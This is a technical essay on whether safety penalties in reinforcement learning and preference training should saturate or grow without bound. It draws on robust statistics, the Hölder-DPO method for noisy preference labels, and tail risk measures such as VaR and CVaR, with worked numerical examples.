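# Should safety penalties saturate or grow without bound on extreme deviations?

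## What it means for a penalty to saturate

A safety penalty is a deduction from the score that an AI system's training maximises. Its size depends on how far the system's behaviour departs from what is safe, or from behaviour its designers already trust. The penalty saturates if, past a certain point, worse departures add little or nothing to it. An unbounded penalty grows without limit as departures get worse. The choice between the two is easy to overlook because it is a detail of the penalty's formula and makes no difference while departures stay small.

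The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that scores each step it takes. The system's policy is its rule for acting: in each situation it gives every available action a probability. Safety enters as a second number, the cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard way of joining the two (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions). Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of

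reward − λ × cost.

The larger the weight λ, the more reward the system gives up to reduce the cost assigned to unsafe behaviour. Designers can fix λ by hand, or the training procedure can adjust it, raising it when the average cost is above a set limit and lowering it when the average is below.

The penalty p(d) is a function of the deviation d, which measures how far things have departed from where they should be. The penalised objective is the expected value of reward − λ p(d). Whether the penalty saturates depends only on p. Raising the weight λ multiplies the penalty on every deviation by the same factor, so a penalty that levels off at 5 still levels off, at 50, when λ is 10.

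In many applications d describes an outcome, such as a robot's speed above its limit or the money lost on a trade, but it can also describe the policy itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tunes language models on people's judgements of their answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most implementations penalise the distance between the new policy and a reference policy. They measure that distance by the KL divergence, an average log-ratio of new to old probabilities. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that they use this penalty because the learned reward always contains some error, and a policy that stays near its starting point should run into less of it. A policy's distance from its reference may not match the harm it causes. A model that rephrases every answer in a new style has moved far from its reference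 without harming anyone, while a model that has changed only its behaviour in one rare situation may still be close to the reference and cause a disaster there.

### Five shapes

Lall and Boyd's Stanford lecture slides, *Non-Quadratic Losses*, describe a penalty function as a way of stating how much we object to errors of different sizes. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) defines a penalty function as one that is continuous, never negative, and zero at exactly the permitted points. This definition does not require the penalty to keep growing far outside the permitted set, so a function that levels off qualifies as well as one that grows without bound.

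Most penalties designers use take one of five shapes. The marginal penalty in the third column is the slope of the curve, or how fast the penalty grows as the deviation grows.

| Shape | Penalty p(d), for d ≥ 0 | Marginal penalty | As d grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 0 up to a threshold h, 1 above it | 0, apart from the jump at h | stays at 1 |
| Capped linear | the smaller of d and K | 1 below K, 0 above K | stays at K |
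| Linear | d | 1 | grows at a steady rate |
| Quadratic | d² | 2d | grows faster and faster |
| Barrier | −L² log(1 − d²/L²) below L, infinite from L on | 2d / (1 − d²/L²) below L | infinite at the finite limit L |

The indicator is the crudest of these and very common. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, assigns a fixed cost at each step in which a robot exceeds its speed limit, touches the ground with a restricted limb or leaves the permitted region. A robot slightly over the speed limit gets the same cost at that step as one going twice as fast, although speeding for longer increases the total over an episode. Some costs in the benchmark do grow with severity. The height cost is zero up to a threshold and rises beyond it, and one version of the hazard cost increases with how far the robot has entered the hazard.

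A capped linear penalty increases from mild to moderate deviations and is constant beyond the cap. Without a cap, a linear penalty increases by the same amount for the thousandth unit of deviation as for the first. A quadratic penalty grows slowly for small deviations, since its slope vanishes as d goes to zero, and steeply for large ones. An exercise by Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, shows the effect of this slow growth near zero. It minimises x²/2 with a quadratic penalty of weight ρ in place of the hard requirement that x equal 1. The solution falls short of 1 by 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.1 for a weight of 9 and 0.01 for a weight of 99, so no finite weight eliminates the shortfall. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, reviews augmented Lagrangian methods, which address this by combining a quadratic penalty with a linear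 term. These methods recover the exact constrained solution more easily, but in deep reinforcement learning they can oscillate and often need careful tuning.

The barrier in the table comes from Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*. It is almost the same as the quadratic for small deviations, rises steeply near L, and is infinite at L. It suits limits that must hold at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque in a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. Boyd and Vandenberghe also fitted the same set of 100 equations in 30 unknowns under several penalty functions, including the absolute value, the square and a log barrier, and each gave a different distribution of leftover errors. The shape of a penalty thus affects which deviations remain after optimisation, as well as how they are scored.

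A penalty saturates if its level has an upper bound, which a falling slope does not guarantee. Lall and Boyd discuss the log Huber penalty, which is quadratic for small errors and logarithmic for large ones. With the changeover at 1, the penalty for a larger error d is 1 + 2 log d. Its slope, 2/d, shrinks towards zero, but the penalty has no upper bound, so it does not saturate.

### Two policies

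Suppose policy A always deviates by 1, while policy B deviates by 100 with probability 1/50 and otherwise not at all. If both earn the same reward, training will favour the one with the lower expected penalty.

| Penalty | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, capped at 5 | 1 | 5/50 = 0.1 |
| Linear | 1 | 100/50 = 2 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 10,000/50 = 200 |

The linear and quadratic penalties both favour A, though by very different margins. Only the capped penalty favours B, making it look ten times safer than A. Even if B's rare deviation were a million instead of 100, its capped penalty would still be 0.1.

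How much a cap distorts the penalty depends on how high it is. With a cap of K, policy B's average penalty is K/50, as long as K is no more than 100, so B looks better than A if the cap is below 50 and worse if it is above 50. For an event of probability q to outweigh a certain deviation of 1, the cap has to exceed 1/q, so a one-in-a-million event requires a cap above a million.

The indicator is just as sensitive to its threshold. With the threshold at 0, A's penalty is 1 and B's is 0.02. With the threshold at 10, A's penalty is 0 and B's is still 0.02, so B is correctly penalized more than A. A barrier with its limit at 10 gives A a penalty of about 1.005 and B an infinite one, and B's would still be infinite if the chance of the large deviation were one in a billion.

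The order of capping and averaging also matters. The figure of 0.1 comes from capping each outcome and then averaging. If we average first, B's mean deviation is 2, which is below the cap of 5, so A is again the better policy.

However, an unbounded penalty can also rank B ahead of A. The log Huber penalty for a deviation of 100 is about 10.2, so B's average penalty is 0.2, compared with 1 for A. B's rare deviation would have to exceed about 44 billion for A to have the lower average. In practice, a penalty that grows this slowly behaves much like one with a cap.

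### Heavy and light tails

Policy B has only one bad outcome, but real deviations vary in size, so the expected penalty also depends on how quickly the probability of a deviation falls as its size grows.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential. Formally, Kwa and colleagues require that e^(st) · P(X > t) go to infinity as t grows, for every s > 0. All other distributions are light-tailed, and the Gaussian is the standard example. Bodik and Thams (2026), in *Extreme proxies for causal identification*, call the Gaussian "essentially bounded" for their purposes, since even a million observations are unlikely to include a value more than five standard deviations above the mean.

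The standard heavy-tailed case is the Pareto distribution. In its simplest form, the chance that a deviation exceeds t is t to the power −a, for t of at least 1. The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With an index of 2, one deviation in 10,000 exceeds 100; with an index of 1, one in 100 does. (Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, have no such index, because their tails do not follow a power law.)

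A capped penalty has a finite average whatever the tail, but an uncapped one may not, depending on the index. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, state that the average of the nth power of a Pareto variable is infinite whenever the index is n or less. So without a cap, a linear penalty has a finite expectation only if the index is above 1, and a quadratic one only if it is above 2. With an index of 1.5, the expected linear penalty is about 2.1 if capped at 5 and exactly 3 if uncapped, while the expected uncapped quadratic penalty is infinite.

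Chen and Wang collect published estimates of indices this low: between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquake losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for both nuclear accidents and cyber losses. When the index is below 1, even the linear penalty has an infinite mean. Chen and Wang grant that no actual loss is infinite, but they argue that such models often fit the data better. They also point out that the average of the recorded losses need not converge as more records are added. Kwa and colleagues note a related property of heavy tails: if the sum of two independent draws is very large, the most likely cause is one enormous draw rather than two fairly large ones. The average penalty from a training run can therefore stay low until a single event dominates it. The estimates come from disasters and crime, not from AI systems, so they show that serious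 harms can have tails this heavy, but not whether the deviations of a particular robot or language model do.

### An error or a catastrophe

The case for saturation is that an extreme value may be wrong. Lall and Boyd attribute outliers to transcription mistakes or misplaced decimal points, and warn that even a few can lead to a poor predictor. Their remedy is a penalty that grows more slowly than the square of the error, so that the fit can have a few large errors and still match the rest of the data well. Robust statistics, the field that studies such remedies, measures the problem with the influence function, the rate at which an estimate changes when a tiny share of the data moves to a given value.

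People who work on safety tend to have the opposite worry, that an extreme value may be real and may be the catastrophe the penalty exists to prevent. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) argues that even limiting the expected cost is too lenient, because it allows catastrophic violations if they are rare enough. The best policy under such a limit may mix rare catastrophes with long stretches of needless caution. Capping the penalty for each outcome makes those catastrophes count even less. Tail risk measures instead give more weight to the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), for instance, is the average loss within a chosen worst fraction of cases.

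Both descriptions apply to policy B. It behaves perfectly 98 per cent of the time, the same share of the data that Lall and Boyd say a robust predictor might fit very well. If the readings of 100 come from a faulty sensor, a cap keeps them from distorting the comparison, and A is the worse policy. But if they are collisions, the cap steers training towards B, the policy that causes them.

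## Why robust statistics limits the influence of extreme observations

If five logged deviations are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the mean and the median (the middle value) are both 4. Changing the 6 to 1,000 raises the mean to 202.8, which is nowhere near any of the five readings, but leaves the median at 4. Changing it to a million would raise the mean to about 200,000, and the median would still be 4.

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, do the same with five measurements of a length, one of which has a misplaced decimal point. The mean goes from 6.29 to 17.65, and the median stays at 6.28. They also show that the bad value escapes the usual test for outliers, which flags any reading more than, say, 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The bad value scores only 1.79 because it has shifted the mean and inflated the standard deviation. No reading out of five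 can score above 4/√5, or about 1.79, so the test also misses the 1,000 in the log above. If the test uses the median instead of the mean, and measures spread by the median distance from it (times a correction factor of 1.4826), the 1,000 scores about 672.

### Influence function and breakdown point

The influence function puts a number on this sensitivity. Let F be the distribution of the data and T(F) the estimate computed from it. Replace a small share ε of the data with readings that all equal x, and call the new distribution F_ε. The influence of x is the change in the estimate per unit of contamination:

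IF(x) = limit of [T(F_ε) − T(F)] / ε as ε goes to 0.

If the old mean is μ, the new mean is (1 − ε)μ + εx, a change of ε(x − μ). Dividing by ε gives the influence, x − μ, which has no upper limit.

Suppose x lies above the median m. Half of the new distribution must lie below the new median m′, and only the old data contribute to that half, so (1 − ε) F(m′) = 1/2. F(m′) is therefore about 1/2 + ε/2, which means the median moves up by about ε / (2f(m)), where f(m) is the density of the data at the median. The influence is therefore 1/(2f(m)) for any x above the median and −1/(2f(m)) for any x below it, regardless of how far away x is.

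This protection makes estimates less precise when the data are clean and Gaussian. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) restates the classical result that, in large samples, the variance of an estimate of this kind is its average squared influence divided by the number of readings. For Gaussian data with standard deviation 1, the average squared influence is 1 for the mean and about 1.57 for the median, so the median needs about 57 per cent more readings to be as precise as the mean.

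The influence function describes the effect of a tiny contamination. The breakdown point measures how much contamination an estimate can withstand. It is the smallest share of the readings that someone would have to replace in order to carry the estimate arbitrarily far away. For the mean, one reading is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/n. For the median of five readings it takes three, and in large samples the share approaches one half. That is the best possible value, as Rousseeuw and Hubert note, since the clean data need to be in the majority. Other robust measures fall in between: the interquartile range, the distance between the first and third quartiles, breaks down at 25 per cent. (Among tail risk measures, VaR is a quantile like the median and has bounded influence, while CVaR averages the tail and does not.)

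### Squared, Huber and Tukey losses

A large family of estimators between the mean and the median work by minimising a penalty. For each candidate estimate θ, every reading x has a residual r = x − θ, which a loss function ρ(r) penalises. The estimate is the θ with the lowest total loss. Marusic and colleagues explain that a reading's influence on the estimate is proportional to the slope of ρ at its residual, which is the reading's marginal penalty.

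Minimising squared loss, ρ(r) = r²/2, gives the mean. The slope of this loss is r, so a residual of 1,000 has a thousand times the influence of a residual of 1.

Huber loss is the same up to a threshold c and continues as a straight line:

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c, and c|r| − c²/2 if |r| > c.

The slope of the Huber loss grows with the size of the residual until it reaches a threshold c, then stays constant, so all readings beyond the threshold have the same amount of influence on the estimate, however extreme they are.

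Tukey's biweight starts out much like squared loss, then bends over and becomes flat. Its slope is r(1 − (r/c)²)² up to c and zero beyond. Adding up the slope gives the loss itself:

ρ(r) = (c²/6) · [1 − (1 − (r/c)²)³] if |r| ≤ c, and c²/6 if |r| > c.

The pull is strongest at a residual of c/√5, about 0.45c, then weakens until it reaches zero at c. Statisticians call a loss redescending if its slope returns to zero like this. The table shows the three losses with c = 3 for Huber and c = 6 for Tukey.

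| Residual | Squared: loss | Squared: slope | Huber: loss | Huber: slope | Tukey: loss | Tukey: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.47 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | 13.5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 2,995.5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

For the log of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1,000, the Huber estimate is the θ at which the pulls sum to zero. The four ordinary readings contribute 14 − 4θ and the extreme one contributes 3, so θ = 4.25. Replacing the 1,000 with a million would give the same estimate. The Tukey estimate is 3.5, the mean of the four ordinary readings, because the fifth has no effect on it.

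Huber loss and Tukey's loss both limit the effect of outliers on the estimate, but only Tukey's loss saturates. Huber loss has a bounded slope but grows without bound, reaching about three million at a residual of a million. The log Huber penalty is also unbounded, even though its slope falls back toward zero as residuals grow.

Safety penalties are usually used to score policies rather than to fit an estimate. Training compares policies by their expected penalty, which is the mean of p(d). Since an observation x has influence x − μ on a mean μ, a single outcome d has influence p(d) minus the average penalty. This influence is bounded only if the penalty itself is bounded, and a bounded slope is not enough. A Huber penalty has a bounded slope but grows without limit, so it limits the influence of an extreme reading on an estimate of a typical value but not on a policy's score.

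The Huber and Tukey penalties both come from robust statistics, but they rank the two policies of the previous section in opposite orders. Policy A always deviates by 1, and policy B deviates by 100 one time in fifty. Under the Huber penalty in the table, A's average is 0.5 and B's is 295.5/50, or about 5.9, so A ranks better. Under the Tukey penalty, A's average is 0.49 and B's is 6/50 = 0.12, so B ranks better.

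### The premises behind saturation

The case for ignoring extremes altogether assumes that extreme values are mostly contamination, that they carry no information about the quantity of interest, and that the data do not react to the choice of estimator. Suppose the log records the force with which a robot arm touches its surroundings. The reading of 1,000 could come from a loose cable in the force sensor or from the arm striking a person, and the log would show the same number either way.

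**Extremes are mostly contamination.** John Tukey and Peter Huber's standard model of bad data treats the data as a mixture, in which a share 1 − ε comes from the distribution of interest and a small share ε comes from somewhere else. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) credits this model with shaping the general strategy of most robust procedures, which is to find the minority cases and give them less weight. The loose cable fits the model well, but the accident does not, because the same arm, under the same policy, produced both it and the harmless readings.

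Even when most extreme readings are faults, a cap can make real danger harder to notice. Suppose the cable produces a reading of 1,000 once in 10,000 steps and a real blow does so once in a million. About 99 per cent of the extreme readings are then faults. Without a cap, the faults add 0.1 to the average penalty and the blows add 0.001, so the average badly overstates the danger. A cap of 5 divides both contributions by 200, but it does not separate faults from blows because it acts only on the number. If the cable comes loose equally often under every policy, the faults add the same amount to each policy's average and, with enough data, do not affect the comparison. The blows differ between policies, and the cap makes those differences 200 times smaller. With little data, a cap is useful protection because one stray fault can outweigh everything else in the average.

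The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a real extreme. In 1983 a NASA satellite instrument measured ozone over Antarctica below 180 Dobson units, the usual measure of the ozone in a column of air. NASA's software flagged these readings as possible errors, which was reasonable because nobody had reliably measured ozone that low before, but it deleted nothing. This account comes from Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team. Pukelsheim (1990) printed his reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, after statisticians had spread a story that NASA missed the hole because its robust software threw the readings away. In mid-1984 the team noticed a sudden rise in the number of flags and compared the satellite data with the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units. The station's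 value was wrong because it had observed at the wrong wavelengths.

Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, add that the station had been a trusted source for checking satellites. New data from it confirmed the low readings in October 1984, and the team submitted an abstract that December. A British group published first, in May 1985. A rule that accepts only ordinary-looking readings would have kept the false reading and discarded the true ones. The flags worked better because they prompted people to investigate. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend using robust methods in the same way, by fitting the majority, seeing what stands out, and then finding out why. A saturating penalty inside a training loop gives extreme deviations less weight but includes no step for investigating them.

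Whether extreme observations carry information about the target depends on what the target is. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the brightness of 47 stars in a cluster against their temperature. Most belong to the main sequence, where brightness rises with temperature. Four giant stars pull the least-squares line so far that it slopes the wrong way, while a robust line follows the main sequence. The giants were observed correctly but are a different kind of star, so someone describing the main sequence is right to set them aside.

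For the robot arm, a robust estimate of the typical force is right whether the 1,000 is a fault or an accident, because the typical force is about 4 either way. The expected harm depends on which it is. A real blow makes up nearly all of the expected harm (1,000 of the 1,014 units in the log), while a reading caused by a loose cable gives no information about it. Safety penalties usually concern expected harm, or something stricter, so this premise fails if the 1,000 is an accident.

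Marusic and colleagues found a related oddity in Bayesian statistics, where an estimate starts from a prior, a distribution of beliefs held before seeing the data. Their method multiplies the prior by e to the power of minus the total loss. Under Tukey's loss with c = 6, each reading's loss lies between 0 and 6, so one reading can change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of at most e⁶, about 400. With a Gaussian prior centred on 4 with standard deviation 10, the estimate would stay close to 4 even if the data were five readings of 1,000. They prove that no amount of bad data can break such an estimate, and they consider this a defect. If all the readings agree on an extreme value, it is sensible to conclude that the value is extreme.

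**Robust statistics assumes that the choice of estimator does not change the data.** Fitting a robust line to the stars does not change their brightness. Likewise, a loose cable fails at the same rate whatever formula the designers use, unless the system can somehow cause the fault. But accidents depend on how the arm moves, which depends on training, which depends on the penalty. The optimiser therefore partly determines the extreme values, a case that the theory of influence functions does not cover because it holds the clean distribution F fixed.

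### Hölder-DPO

The three premises fit one problem in AI training rather well: people who compare a language model's answers sometimes mark the wrong one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such comparisons. For each pair it computes a margin

g = β · [log(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))],

where π is the model's probability for an answer, π_ref is that of the reference model, and β is a constant. The margin is positive if training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer. The loss is −log σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)) turns the margin into a probability that the label is as recorded.

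If someone has swapped the labels on a preference pair, a well-trained model will have a very negative margin g on that pair. The loss is then close to |g| and its slope close to 1. DPO thus treats a mislabelled pair much as Huber loss treats an outlier, limiting its influence without reducing it toward zero as the error grows.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, seek a training objective under which extreme labeling errors lose their influence. They model the data as a mixture in which a share ε of the preference pairs, less than half, has flipped labels. They call an objective redescending if the influence of a flipped pair goes to zero as the answer wrongly marked as worse becomes arbitrarily better. They prove that DPO and four variants lack this property, although other researchers designed three of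 those variants with noisy labels in mind. Under one of the four, IPO, a flipped pair's influence can grow without bound.

Their replacement, Hölder-DPO, swaps the KL divergence implicit in DPO for a Hölder divergence. A second theorem shows that the flipped pair's influence is then its DPO gradient multiplied by σ(g)^γ, where γ is a positive constant, set to 2 in most experiments. With γ = 2, a pair at g = 0 has a weight of 0.125, compared with 0.5 under DPO. At g = −5 the weight is about 0.00004, compared with 0.99. The influence therefore redescends, provided that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly. In their implementation, the loss for one pair is −3σ(g)² + 2σ(g)³, which always lies between −1 and 0, so it saturates as Tukey's does.

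The method also estimates how many labels are wrong. If the objective ignores flipped pairs, the model in effect fits only the clean share of the data, 1 − ε, so an extra scale factor ξ, fitted along with the model, should come out near 1 − ε. To find the suspect pairs, the procedure ranks all pairs by σ(g) and takes the lowest-ranked share. This step also assumes that a correctly trained model gives flipped labels a probability close to zero, which is a mathematical form of the first premise, that any label the model gives a very low probability is an error.

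In their first experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true ranking. They used 10,000 clean pairs and flipped 10 to 40 per cent of the labels at random. Hölder-DPO earned the highest average reward at every noise level. Its estimate of the flipped share was accurate up to 20 per cent and too low above that. At 40 per cent, with γ = 2, it estimated 24 per cent, and 93 per cent of the pairs it picked out had been flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41 per cent but lowered the precision to 83 per cent.

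On a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against the preferred answers in the test data. The figures are the share of comparisons each model won.

| Training loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| R-DPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The gains over plain DPO are about five percentage points, on models that are small by current standards. R-DPO, which has a weaker proven guarantee, did slightly worse than DPO.

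The team then applied the method to Anthropic's HH dataset, a widely used set of human judgments comparing how helpful and harmless answers are, without flipping any labels. The method estimated that about 25 per cent of the labels were wrong, in line with earlier studies. Removing the suspect pairs improved every training method, and plain DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

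This is good evidence that a redescending influence helps with label noise. In the experiments with artificial flips, all three premises hold by construction, since the extreme pairs are errors, they point the wrong way, and their number does not depend on how the model behaves. Real labels fit these premises less neatly. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes much of the noise to subjective judgement and to annotators who answer differently at different times, which more data will not fix. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a later method for correcting labels, distinguishes pairs whose label should be reversed from pairs that should not count in either direction. *PORT* (2026) lists several milder remedies than a vanishing weight that other researchers have chosen, including label smoothing, filtering with a separate reward model, and a "Winsorized" DPO that limits the influence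 of outlier pairs.

Fujisawa and colleagues explicitly treat the majority opinion in the data as the truth and minority opinions as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxicity but inappropriate for deliberation. Their examples from the HH dataset suggest that the assumption can also fail on safety. In one, a user asks how to take cocaine, and in another, where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both answers in each pair comply with the request, and the annotator marked the slightly more informative one as worse. Fujisawa and colleagues count these labels as flipped because the more informative answer is more helpful. But an annotator asked to weigh harm would have good reason to prefer the less informative answer. On that reading, the labels were right, and the filter removed correct judgements about dangerous requests because they did not fit the pattern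 in the rest of the data.

The weight σ(g)^γ measures how strongly the model disagrees with a label, not how harmful an answer is, and none of these experiments penalises catastrophic behaviour. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so g is 0 for every pair and all labels count equally. Suppose that thousands of comparisons then reward bold answers, while three correctly mark a bold answer as disastrous. The larger group pushes g below zero on those three pairs. Under DPO, the three pairs' influence on training grows as the model moves further in the wrong direction, whereas under Hölder-DPO it soon shrinks to almost nothing.

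## How tail risk measures count the worst outcomes

Banks and insurers also have to put a number on rare, large losses, and researchers in reinforcement learning have borrowed their measures. A tail risk measure takes the whole distribution of losses and returns one figure that depends mainly on its bad end. Let L be the loss, such as the safety cost of an episode, with larger values worse, and let α be the worst fraction of cases, such as 0.1. Value at risk is the lowest level that the loss exceeds with probability at most α:

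VaR_α = the smallest t for which P(L > t) ≤ α.

Conditional value at risk, which many authors call expected shortfall, is the average loss within the worst fraction α. (Financial papers often name the level by the remaining share, so their "99% level" means α = 0.01.) Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, rewrote this average as a minimum:

CVaR_α = minimum over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }.

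As t increases, the formula's first term grows at rate 1 and its second shrinks at rate P(L > t)/α. These rates are equal where P(L > t) = α, so the t that minimises the sum is the VaR. At that t, dividing by α turns the expected excess over all cases into the average excess over the worst ones, and adding t gives their average loss. The formula made CVaR practical to optimise because a program can search over t and the decision together, without computing the VaR first. For a portfolio with sampled returns, the problem reduces to linear programming. VaR is much harder to minimise from such samples because it can have many local minima.

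Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten. With α = 0.1, the VaR is 0 because the chance of a cost above 0 is exactly 0.1. The CVaR is 100, the average cost of the ten bad episodes. If each of those ten had a cost of 10,000 instead, the VaR would still be 0, but the CVaR would rise to 10,000.

| Worst fraction α | VaR before | VaR after | CVaR before | CVaR after |
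|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

At α = 0.2, the worst fifth consists of ten bad episodes and ten harmless ones. CVaR averages the costs of all twenty, while VaR is the cost at the boundary of that fifth, where episodes are harmless, so it stays at 0 however bad the other ten become. At α = 0.05, there are more bad episodes than the worst fraction can hold, so VaR rises if they all get worse. But if only five of the ten rise to 10,000, VaR stays at 100 while CVaR rises to 10,000.

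The case α = 0.1 is a boundary case, where any t from 0 to 100 attains the minimum in the formula, since t + 0.1 × (100 − t)/0.1 is always 100. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) distinguishes the lower end of such an interval from the upper end. The definition above picks the lower end, 0. With the upper end, VaR would go from 100 to 10,000. CVaR is the same under both conventions.

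Acerbi and Tasche also warn against the common shortcut of averaging all losses at or above the VaR. At α = 0.2 the VaR is 0 and every loss is at least 0, so the shortcut gives the mean of all the losses, 10, instead of the CVaR, 50.

### The penalty inside each measure

An indicator penalty that equals 1 when the cost L exceeds a threshold h, and 0 otherwise, has an average of P(L > h). VaR is the lowest threshold at which that average is no more than α. Requiring VaR to stay at or below h therefore limits how often the cost exceeds h but not by how much, so an optimiser can meet the requirement while making the rare excesses larger. CVaR replaces the indicator with a penalty that is zero up to the threshold and then rises linearly with slope 1/α.

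*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) places CVaR in a family of measures that all minimise t + E[g(L − t)] over t and differ only in the function g. For CVaR, g(x) = max(x, 0)/α. Choosing g(x) = (e^(βx) − 1)/β, where β > 0 sets the aversion to risk, gives the entropic risk measure. Solving for the best t turns it into

entropic risk = (1/β) · log E[e^(βL)].

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023), an overview of the field, says that entropic risk is the most widely used measure in risk-sensitive sequential decisions. It weighs severity against rarity very differently from CVaR. The three policies below have the same mean cost, but each fails one-tenth as often as the one above it, and its failures are ten times as severe.

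| Cost of a failure | Chance of failure | Mean | VaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Entropic risk, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 540 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 9,309 |

CVaR at α = 0.1 is the same for all three. As long as the failures fit inside the worst tenth of outcomes, it is ten times the mean, and a linear penalty counts one disaster of size 1,000 the same as ten of size 100. Lowering α to 0.001 separates them, giving CVaRs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Entropic risk is sensitive to the rarest failure without such tuning, but it is infinite for every heavy-tailed loss, whatever the value of β. This is because E[e^(βL)] is at least e^(βt) · P(L > t) for every t, and for a heavy-tailed loss that product grows without limit as t increases.

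Tail risk measures cannot restore severity that the cost function has already cut off. In the earlier example, policy A always deviates by 1, and policy B deviates by 100 one time in fifty. At α = 0.1 the VaR is 1 for A and 0 for B, so VaR favours B, as the cap of 5 did. The CVaR is 1 for A and 20 for B. But if the designers cap each deviation at 5 before computing the CVaR, B's falls to 0.02 × 5/0.1 = 1, the same as A's.

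### How one observation moves VaR and CVaR

The median is the VaR at α = 1/2, and the derivation of its influence function carries over to other values of α. Let v be the VaR and f(v) the density of losses there. Moving a small share ε of the data to a value z above v raises the VaR by about (1 − α)ε/f(v), and moving it below v lowers the VaR by about αε/f(v). Hence

IF of VaR at z = (1 − α)/f(v) if z > v, and −α/f(v) if z < v.

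For CVaR, the minimum formula saves most of the work. Since t = v already minimises the expression, a slight change in t has no first-order effect, and CVaR responds like the mean of v + max(L − v, 0)/α with v held fixed. As with any mean, subtracting the average gives the influence:

IF of CVaR at z = v + max(z − v, 0)/α − CVaR_α.

This function is constant below v and rises with slope 1/α above it. At α = 0.01, each extra unit in an extreme reading raises the CVaR a hundred times as much as it raises the mean.

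The influence of a loss z on VaR is bounded, but the bound can be high because the density far out in the tail is low. If losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and α = 0.01, the influence on VaR is 99 for every z above v. The influence on CVaR is −1 at v and rises by 100 with each unit beyond it, reaching 99 at v + 1. VaR is therefore more sensitive than CVaR to moderately extreme losses, those less than one unit above v.

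Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, derived these functions and tested them on 1,000 loss scenarios that the bank Société Générale supplied for a portfolio of derivatives with hundreds of risk factors. At the 99% level, the VaR was 8.887 million dollars and the CVaR 9.291 million, less than 5 per cent apart. They then added one more loss to the data and recomputed both. With their estimator, a loss added in the extreme tail moves the VaR from the eleventh-worst original scenario to the tenth-worst, however large that loss is. The CVaR keeps rising as the added loss grows. By the formula above, a single extra loss of 20 million would raise the CVaR by about 1.1 million, or 12 per cent.

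A bounded measure also needs a robust estimate to limit the influence of extreme readings. An analyst can estimate VaR from a Gaussian curve centred on zero and fitted to the data, rather than directly from the sorted data. VaR is then a fixed multiple of the fitted standard deviation, and Cont and colleagues show that the influence of one reading grows with the square of its size.

### Subadditivity against robustness

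The case for CVaR in finance rested more on how it treats combined risks than on its sensitivity to extremes. A risk measure is subadditive if the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. A subadditive measure is coherent if it also meets three milder conditions: a position whose losses are never smaller than another's has at least as much risk, adding a guaranteed loss raises the risk by exactly that amount, and doubling every loss doubles the risk.

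VaR is not subadditive. Acerbi and Tasche give an example with two bonds that never default together. If each loses 100 with probability 0.06, then at α = 0.1 each has a VaR of 0, because it defaults less than 10% of the time. The pair loses 100 with probability 0.12, so its VaR is 100. The CVaR is 60 for each bond and 100 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 120. If two robots on a factory floor had the same risks as these bonds, each would pass a VaR check that the floor as a whole would fail.

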